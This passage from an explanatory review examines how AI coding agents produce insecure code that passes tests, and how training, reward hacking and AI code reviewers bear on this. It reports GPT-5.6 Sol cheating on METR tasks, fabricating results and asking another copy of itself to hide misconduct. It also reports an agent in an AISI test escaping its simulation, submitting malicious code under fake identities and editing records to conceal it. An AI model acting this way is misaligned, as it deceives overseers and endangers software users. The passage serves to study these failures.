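Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, also found that naming the category of flaw barely helped, while hints that included a specific malicious input and the correct response to it helped more. They conclude that the difficulty lies in working out how a known type of flaw could threaten the specific code being written.

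### Newer models

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks agents on an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in low scores. But for the five pairings that Zhao and colleagues also tested, its scores for working code and for secure code are within 4 percentage points of theirs.

In September 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported the company's highest score so far, for a model Anthropic had released that month. The table compares it with earlier Anthropic models, all running in Claude Code.

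| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |

Fable 5.1 produced insecure code that passed the functional tests on half of all tasks, compared with 39 percent for Sonnet 4, even though Fable 5.1's working code is much more likely to be secure. Sonnet 4's figure is lower because more than half of its solutions failed the functional tests and would not have been used. As models get better at writing working code, functional tests catch fewer of their insecure solutions.

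These scores are harder to interpret because the original fixes are public, and a model may remember them from training or look them up. Wang and colleagues had to forbid agents from searching online for the fixes because they did it so often. When Endor Labs concludes that an agent recalled or copied a fix, it counts the solution as a failure. If it had counted those solutions as successes, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4 percent and Fable 5.1 41.3 percent. Even then, half of Opus 5's working solutions would have been insecure. Endor Labs also changed its scoring and its detection of cheating during 2026, so small differences between the rows mean little.

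Wang and colleagues also found a gap between working and secure code in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 166 of its working solutions to SusVibes tasks, the secure ones more often included a defence against the specific flaw that the hidden tests targeted. But solutions for which the agent had run any security test were slightly *less* likely to be secure than the rest. This result is tentative, because harder tasks may have prompted more testing and GPT-5.6 Sol itself did the labelling. Still, an agent's report that it ran security tests should give a reviewer little reassurance unless the tests covered the right attack.

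Training can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on examples that included planning for security risks and writing security tests. On 420 web-programming tasks, its score for working and secure code rose from 18 to 34 percent. On 100 features from real projects, it rose only from 13 to 15 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Do other benchmarks agree?

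Other benchmarks also find that a large share of working code is insecure, though they test different kinds of programs and judge security differently.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, all involving memory errors. Chen and colleagues traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and asked the agent to make that change. The SusVibes tasks instead start from the code just before the fix, which may be years after the mistake. The best pairing, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 49 tasks, but about half of that code failed the security checks. Its code was both working and secure for 25 tasks (23.8 percent).

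For those checks, the researchers ran a program known to trigger the original flaw, then used a scanner to look for new ones. They examined 120 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged about half to be false alarms. Just 4.9 percent of all solutions counted as insecure on the scanner's evidence alone, so removing the false alarms would raise the average secure score by only two or three percentage points.

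*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 307 programming tasks, each of which can be set in Python, C++ or JavaScript. The model receives only a written description of the program. No model wrote code that both worked and was secure for as many as 15 percent of the tasks in any language, although the strongest wrote working Python for nearly 39 percent. Using a coding agent instead of a plain model didn't reliably improve the results.

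A program's output can be poor evidence of its security. In one example from Patir and colleagues, two programs receive a file path that points outside the permitted folder. Both return nothing and exit without an error. The secure program rejects the path immediately, while the insecure one first tries to open the file. To tell them apart, the researchers record what each program does as it runs and have a language model judge the record. The security scores therefore depend partly on the model's judgement.

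Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks and confirmed 170 "silent failures" in 1,030 runs, or 16.5 percent. A silent failure is code that passes the available functional tests but contains a vulnerability. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that put user input into a system command. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

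The lower figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. The 1,030 runs include code that failed the functional tests, so 16.5 percent isn't the insecure share of working code. The researchers reviewed working code by hand only if a scanner reported a serious problem or a formula gave the code a high risk score, based on patterns such as user input appearing alongside a dangerous operation. One researcher reviewed all the flagged code and a second independently reviewed some of it, which removed false alarms. But a missing permission check may match none of the patterns and never reach a reviewer, so 170 is probably an undercount. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, so the study provides little evidence about current models.

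The benchmarks can understate or overstate how often code is unsafe. A solution that passes SusVibes's security tests has avoided one known flaw but may contain others that the tests don't cover. Faulty tests can also reject secure code, just as tests in the benchmarks that OpenAI audited rejected working code. Endor Labs leaves some tasks out of its scores because their security tests require details that an agent could hardly guess.

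### What would human programmers score?

The original human-written code scores zero on SusVibes because Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks where that code had failed the security tests.

This makes a score of 37.4 percent look better than it may be. Suppose developers write such features securely 60 percent of the time. If a researcher selects only the features where developers failed, those developers score zero. A second group with the same skill could score close to 60 percent on the same tasks, or somewhat less if the tasks are harder than average. A fair comparison would give the requests to developers who had never worked on those features. The published scores include no such group, so they can't show whether current models write less secure code than people do.

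Chen and colleagues found new scanner warnings in 4.9 percent of the agents' solutions, or 2.6 percent when they counted only warnings absent from the human version of the same change. They conclude from this that human developers introduce fewer security problems. But this evidence is weak, because they did not count warnings that appeared only in the human version, and about half of the warnings were false.

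The insecure share also doesn't apply to all AI-written code, because of how the tasks were chosen. Suppose 5 percent of a company's changes are as risky as the SusVibes tasks and the rest are harmless. If 57 percent of the risky changes that pass their tests are insecure, about 3 percent of all passing changes will be insecure. A developer who submits 44 changes a month, the average at the company that He and colleagues studied, would still submit about one insecure change a month.

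These results are not evidence that the agents introduced flaws on purpose. Habits learned from human code could explain why the agents failed on tasks where human developers had also failed, as could training that rewards passing functional tests. However, the benchmarks weren't designed to detect sabotage, so an agent that left out a check on purpose would get the same score as one that forgot it.

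### Fewer textbook flaws, more that depend on the whole system

The kinds of flaw appear to be changing. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* describes a July 2026 test in which Theori, a security company, used five models from Anthropic and OpenAI to build 28 applications, then examined them with its own scanning product. The product reported 8,827 possible flaws. After Theori merged duplicates and built working attacks to confirm the rest, 434 remained.

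Theori's staff found hardly any injection flaws, though they had expected to find them everywhere. Without being asked, the models used prepared statements, which keep a user's input separate from the database command. According to Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, well-documented flaws like these are also simpler and take less context to recognise and fix.

The most common problem was resource exhaustion, where a user can overload the system, for example by requesting unlimited records at once. SecurityWeek reports that it accounted for 93 of the 434 flaws, or 21 percent. Preventing it requires knowing how many requests the service should handle or how large an uploaded file may be, and the code often doesn't specify either. Exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys written into the code, made up nearly half of the most severe findings. Functional tests don't reveal this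 problem because an application with a default key works normally.

Access-control flaws, which let users reach data they have no permission to see, made up 11 percent of findings in the small applications and 28 percent in the one large application, a rewrite of an old website system. A large application may have hundreds of places where a user can request data, and each needs the right check. If a model gets the check right 99 percent of the time, independently in each place, an application with 10 such places has about a 90 percent chance of having no gaps, while one with 300 has about a 5 percent chance.

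Sometimes the code for a single feature doesn't show that it is unsafe. Compagna describes a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, in which the agent had to make the error log available over the network. The simplest way is to register the log as an ordinary file, which takes one harmless-looking line. But Home Assistant's web server delivers such files without checking whether the user has logged in, so anyone on the network could have read the log. The agent running Fable 5.1 noticed this because it had read the server's file-handling code before writing anything. No other pairing of agent and model that Endor Labs tested solved the task securely.

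Human reviewers also tend to miss access-control flaws, as Paul and colleagues found in Chromium OS. If AI systems now avoid flaws that can be recognised from one line, the remaining flaws will be harder for reviewers to catch.

Theori's figures are only moderate evidence of such a change. The company sells the scanner it used and didn't compare the applications with any built by people. Most of its figures are shares, so a fall in injection flaws would raise the share of access-control mistakes even if models made no more of them than before. More than half of the findings (238 of 434) came from the one large application. Its access-control problems may reflect its size, as Theori believes, or something specific to the old system it replaced.

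### Vulnerabilities found in real software

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. It found 78 among 46,831 security advisories between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of the 78 high or critical. The lab warns that its results may contain errors, and its recent entries list an AI model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier.

Those 78 are about 0.17 percent of the advisories, but AI systems probably caused a larger share. The lab can count a case only if it finds signs that an AI tool wrote the code, and many projects remove those signs. Researchers also normally start from the fix to trace a flaw to its origin, and only 24 percent of the advisories came with a fix.

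In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, calls the count a lower bound. He points to OpenClaw, an AI assistant program with more than 300 advisories. AI tools appear to have written much of its code, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. He estimates the true total is 5 to 10 times the count, or 390 to 780 vulnerabilities, which is at most about 1.7 percent of all the advisories. Even an exact total wouldn't show whether AI-written code is less secure than human-written code, because nobody knows how much of the software behind those advisories was written by AI.

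InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code could explain the rise, but so could more scrutiny of a few popular projects, or more tools that leave a visible mark on the code they write.

Vulnerabilities in AI-written code may also take years to appear in such counts. In the mature projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, flaws lasted four years on average, so most flaws written in 2025 would still be undiscovered. People can find flaws much faster in a new, closely watched project. One OpenClaw flaw on Georgia Tech's list affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. The program had a setting to accept messages only from people on an approved list, but if the list was empty, it accepted messages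 from everyone. A test that put one person on the list and checked that their messages arrived would have passed.

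## Why might an AI system produce the flaws its checkers miss?

Checks remove the flaws that are easy to find, so most of those that reach users are hard to find. This follows from simple arithmetic, even if the AI system has no tendency to produce hard-to-find flaws. Training can increase their share by rewarding work that looks right over work that is right, though the evidence on this is mixed. A system could also plant a flaw on purpose. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into real software during a test, but a person stopped it.

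### What filtering does on its own

Suppose an author puts 100 flaws into a large program. Ninety are easy to catch, and a check catches them 95 percent of the time. The other ten are hard, and it catches them 10 percent of the time. On average, 4.5 easy flaws and 9 hard ones get through, so the hard flaws go from a tenth of the total to two thirds without anyone favouring them.

| Change to the example | Easy flaws that get through | Hard flaws that get through | Hard share |
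|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 9 | 67% |
| Someone repeats the check independently | 0.2 | 8.1 | 97% |
| The author makes 9 easy flaws instead of 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 95% |
| The check catches half of the hard flaws | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |

A second check as good as the first would look much worse than it is. The first check caught 86.5 percent of the flaws, but the second would catch only 38 percent of the rest, because the first already removed most of the easy ones.

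A more careful author also helps less than one might expect. Cutting the easy flaws from 90 to 9 reduces the total number of flaws by 81 percent, but the number that get past the checks by only 30 percent. If an AI model stopped making textbook mistakes but didn't otherwise change, almost all the flaws that reached its users would be hard ones.

Filtering can't give users more hard flaws than the author wrote, though. If the number of hard flaws per thousand lines rises, something other than filtering must be the cause. To identify it, researchers have to examine the author's work before it is checked.

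### How training on approval could favour flaws

Checks used in training change the model itself, whereas a filter only discards its outputs. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss certain flaws, the reward model will probably miss them too.

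Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts at a task are sound, 40 percent are obviously flawed and 20 percent are subtly flawed. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound attempts, 5 percent of the obviously flawed ones and 95 percent of the subtly flawed ones. The subtly flawed attempts look slightly better than the sound ones because they leave out an awkward but necessary step. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

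| Rounds of training | Sound | Obviously flawed | Subtly flawed | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 57% |
| 1 | 63% | 4% | 33% | 89% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94% |

Training helps at first by removing the obvious flaws. After that, subtly flawed work slowly replaces sound work while the approval rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the system was steadily improving.

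If reviewers approved 85 percent of the subtly flawed attempts instead of 95 percent, training would slowly remove those as well. The result therefore depends on whether reviewers approve flawed work slightly more or slightly less often than sound work, which is hard to know in advance.

### An experiment with human evaluators, and its problems

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea on people. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answer, and another to solve programming problems. People then judged the models' work from before and after the training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

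The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one built from judgements of that task and one from general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
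|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely did. The researchers counted misses only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Filtering can't explain the increase, because nobody removed any work beforehand.

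The programs show how this might happen. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the evaluator's first test, while wrong programs from after it could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, and they contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the full test set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the flaws.

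When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was right more often, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less. That suggests the flawed reward was responsible.

But mistakes in the setup may explain much of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages the questions were about. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from them. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

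Chandna and colleagues then reran the questions with the general reward, using a newer model and supplying the missing text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but there was still no reward hacking as they defined it (a rising reward with falling accuracy). Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the older model or how the researchers prompted it. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper had not mentioned it.

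The critics' case is strong for the questions, so those figures are now poor evidence about normal training. Their case is weaker for the programming task, where they did not repeat the training. The setup cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Only ten evaluators took part, and nobody in this exchange has repeated the human study with these flaws fixed. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this kind of misleading behavior has occurred in real products trained on users' reactions.

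### Tests as the target

Developers can avoid some of these problems by replacing human approval with automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how they now train models on mathematics and code by rewarding outcomes that a program can verify, such as a correct final answer. Confident prose doesn't affect whether code passes a test suite. But this training neither rewards nor penalizes anything the tests leave out, and the model can still find shortcuts to passing them.

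Researchers disagree about how far better training methods can help. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that when a model is learning to exploit a shortcut, its internal numbers change in noticeably different directions than in clean training. Keeping the changes close to the clean directions delayed reward hacking on mathematical tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that reward hacking follows from optimising a capable model for an imperfect measure, whatever the details of the training. A method that only delays reward hacking is compatible with both views.

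Tests may also steer an agent in the wrong direction while it works, without any further training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had 15 models write four kinds of network software and then attacked the results. Each model worked under three conditions:

- a description of what the program should do, with no tests and no way to run the code
- the same description, with five to eight functional tests and the means to run them
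- the tests together with a full list of security requirements

When MiniMax-2.5 had functional tests but no security requirements, its programs for forwarding web requests passed all the tests, but attacks on the programs succeeded 42 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent both when the model had no tests and when it had the tests and the security requirements. Li and colleagues suggest that the model introduced new weaknesses while changing its code to pass the tests.

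This result comes from one model and one protocol. With three programs and four attacks on each, the rise is from about three successful attacks in 12 to about five, which could easily be chance. The median model's web programs resisted every attack in all three conditions.

A much larger change appeared in programs that put internet messages back together from fragments. These programs should reject fragments that overlap, because different computers may combine them into different messages. When the models had no tests, no more than 9 percent of attacks worked against any model's programs. With tests, Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that passed them all, but 22 of 25 attacks on those programs worked. The programs joined the fragments in order, although the instructions included the rule about overlaps. The tests checked for correct reassembly but never required a program to reject fragments.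 When Kimi-2.6 also had the full security requirements, only 2 of 27 attacks worked.

A few lucky attacks can't explain a difference that large, but it comes from only three programs by one model. The median success rate for this kind of program fell from 2 percent without tests to 0 percent with them, so giving agents tests doesn't usually have this effect.

### Knowing about a defence and leaving it out

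When a model leaves out a defence it has learned about, the omission can look deliberate. Li and colleagues found an example in DNS resolvers, the programs that look up websites' numerical addresses. A resolver can protect itself from forged replies by randomly capitalising letters in the name it sends, such as "eXamPLe.cOm", and rejecting any reply that doesn't repeat the pattern. A forger who can't see the query has to guess the capitals, and the ten letters in that name allow 1,024 patterns.

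Thirteen of the 14 models mentioned this defence when the researchers asked which security checks a resolver needs. But none of the 42 resolvers the models wrote included it, even though the models had the security requirements.

The requirements had left the defence out. When the researchers added a paragraph requiring it, the success rate of the corresponding attack fell from 100 to 34 percent. Most of the models, therefore, most likely could have written the defence but implemented only what the specification required, as a human programmer might. Two models still failed every time after the change, possibly because they lacked the skill.

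The same work also shows that several models can make the same mistake. Across the three conditions, 194 of the 231 successful attacks on resolvers exploited just two missing checks: the defence against forged replies and a limit on how long the resolver should keep an answer before looking it up again. The functional tests checked that a resolver discarded expired answers, but not that it limited how long it could keep them. Seven models left the limit out even though the requirements stated it. A company that asked a different model to write a second version would often get the same vulnerability.

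Tools that detect deliberate flaws don't necessarily detect the ones that training favours. A probe is a small program that looks for signs of a given behaviour in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had trained a model to sabotage programs when it received a hidden signal, and built a probe that recognised its flawed code almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to their own model's wrong programs, and it did little better than chance.

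### Cheating that evaluators could see

Reward hacking is easiest to recognise when a model attacks the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

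METR reports a model's results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
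| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An evaluator who accepted every pass would have reached an estimate more than 20 times the usual one. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

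The model also cheated outside METR's tasks. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the model "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was open. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch more serious things, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it only to avoid detection. If developers remove the misconduct they can see, most of what remains will be hidden, so a clean record could come from either a well-behaved model or one that avoids detection.

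OpenAI tries to reduce this danger by not training on the model's written reasoning, so that the model is under less pressure to hide its intentions there. METR says outsiders can't confirm whether this works without deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's report needed OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### An attempt to plant malicious code

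Reward hacking and sabotage may be connected. In work Anthropic published in November 2025, learning to reward hack in training also led models to sabotage. If this happens outside experiments, a training process that tolerates cheating on tests could produce a system that damages work for reasons other than passing them. The work shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in released models.

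*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. In July 2026 AISI discovered that one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, had gone outside the simulation and submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

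The method resembles the XZ backdoor campaign, but Jia Tan spent more than two years on that, while all the conduct AISI reported took place within four days.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The runs weren't all independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

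Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task, and AISI found no sign that it wanted to harm the project for its own sake. The incident therefore differs from one in which a system pursues hidden aims, though the difference wouldn't have mattered to the people who would have installed the software.

AISI made the behaviour more likely by giving the agents open internet access, turning off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and misconfiguring some runs so that the task appeared impossible without going outside the permitted area. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It has found no real-world harm and no clear sign of similar conduct in ordinary use.

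The maintainer's refusal shows that review can stop such an attempt, at least when the submission looks suspicious. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A plausible mistake submitted without the fake supporters would have been harder for the reviewer to catch.

### Ability, tendency and ordinary conduct

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are much more reassuring. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions "very low but not negligible". It also rated this risk "very low" for Mythos 5. On 25 June, a month before the start of the behaviour that AISI found, Anthropic (2026) corrected that model's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published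 in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties, meaning signs of unwanted aims or conduct.

These ratings and AISI's findings don't directly contradict each other. AISI observed what a model did in a few dozen difficult runs without its usual safeguards. Anthropic estimated the risk of serious harm from the model, which also depends on the safeguards around it. A model could try to plant malicious code in some unusual tests and still deserve a low rating for catastrophic risk. A low rating therefore doesn't rule out the model trying to plant a flaw in code it writes.

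The risk a model poses depends on its ability to do harm as well as its tendency to try. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model the "best-aligned" it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Suppose an older model tries to sabotage one task in 10,000, and checks catch 99 percent of its attempts. Sabotage then gets through in one task in a million. If a newer model tries in only one task in 100,000 but 80 percent of its attempts get through, sabotage gets through in eight tasks in a million, even though the newer model tries a tenth as often.

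Tests measure a model's ability better than its ordinary behaviour. A model that finds a way to plant malicious code in a test has shown that it can, but how often it would do so in real work depends on its tasks, its instructions and who is watching. An agent might also behave worse in a test than in real work because it takes the test for a game, or better because it recognises that evaluators are watching. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of being evaluated.

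Records of ordinary use avoid that problem, but they include only the misconduct that someone detects. Suppose a company monitors a million ordinary sessions and finds no sabotage. By the 3/N rule, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, provided its monitoring would catch every case. If the monitoring catches only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 30 in a million. No number of clean sessions can rule out a kind of sabotage that the monitoring never catches.

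## Can AI reviewers find what people and tests miss?

AI reviewers have found many flaws that people and tests had missed for years, including the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs. It is much harder to tell how many they miss, because the biggest searches of 2026 counted only the flaws the models reported. When several models have searched the same code, each has missed many flaws that another found. People also have to decide which reports are right, and the models produce reports faster than people can check them.

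### CriticGPT

In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To get code with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers let the contractors try their bugs on an AI critic and asked them to choose ones it missed at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

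The human reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. In blind comparisons, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time. The figure was 63 percent for mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, which were easier for people because a person had already noticed each one.

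In one example, CriticGPT pointed out a flaw in a function ChatGPT had written, which was meant to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir2".

McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did poorly mainly because their reviews were short, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough. They think some people could surely beat the models. The experiment therefore shows that AI reviewers did better than ordinary paid reviewers, and that comparison may matter more in practice than one with the best reviewers.

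CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could make its reviews longer or shorter, and longer ones caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they had little chance of catching bugs that CriticGPT missed.

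CriticGPT also learned from people's ratings, which could have taught it to write convincing reviews instead of correct ones. The inserted bugs reduced this risk because the raters knew about them and could check whether a review mentioned them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search widely used open-source projects for flaws that nobody had planted, and by 2 November 2026 it had counted 37,966 findings (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the count includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the models produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings, about 17 percent, and judged 94.2 percent of those to be real.

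Mythos Preview was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was than at identifying real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings from the project's first months that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6 percent of them to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be that serious. The 90.6 percent rate may not hold for the other findings, because Anthropic gives priority to those it considers most serious.

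Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported, or plans to report, to the software's maintainers. Most entries show little more than a date, a severity rating and a numerical fingerprint of the finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that the published details haven't changed. The security company VulnCheck sorted the entries as they stood on 2 November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full breakdown.

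| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that so many duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on the 94.2 percent. The withdrawals might, but the duplicates don't, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that its own models reported more than once, and such a bug can be real. Duplicates mean that the models found fewer separate flaws than the headline figure suggests. If they were as common among all 37,966 findings as in the ledger, about 8,500 would be repeats, though the ledger isn't a random sample.

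The number of fixes is also uncertain. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629, nearly three times the number marked as fixed in the ledger, and it isn't clear why the two differ. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. This may reflect the maintainers' workload more than the quality of the findings. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

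On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It reported more than 29,000 findings, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more findings but only about 400 more reviews. At that rate of review, the outside firms would need several years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

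The company responded with OSS Scanner, which scans projects at their maintainers' request and lets the maintainers check the results themselves. Anthropic had already been sending unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. This gets findings to the people who know the code best, but it also gives them the work that the security firms couldn't keep up with.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The ledger only partly answers that objection, since most of the details are still secret. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That doesn't show the rest were harmless, because the project aimed to find them before attackers did.

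### Curl's 45 reports

Curl, a program for transferring data over networks, is a good test because its developers publish their verdicts on the reports they receive. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code by Anthropic's AI, Mythos. The code was a hard target because people and tools had already searched it intensively. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, confirmed one vulnerability from the scan, of low severity. According to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*, he concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

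In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in one email, rating one as medium severity and 44 as low. When VulnCheck looked, curl had published 34 of the reports. Of those, the maintainers had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were, and they still had nine to assess. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives their verdicts on all 45.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
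| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

These results look excellent or poor depending on whether we count real problems or only vulnerabilities. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 percent, which is close to the 94.2 percent that Anthropic reports for findings reviewed by security firms. But the maintainers considered only 11 percent to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because it involves an attack that the project doesn't try to prevent. Much of the disagreement about AI reviewers may come from confusing these two rates.

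Curl's maintainers had also begun to classify very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted more of the reports a year earlier. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they describe far too many problems as vulnerabilities. The reports were also far too long, and their suggested fixes usually needed more human work.

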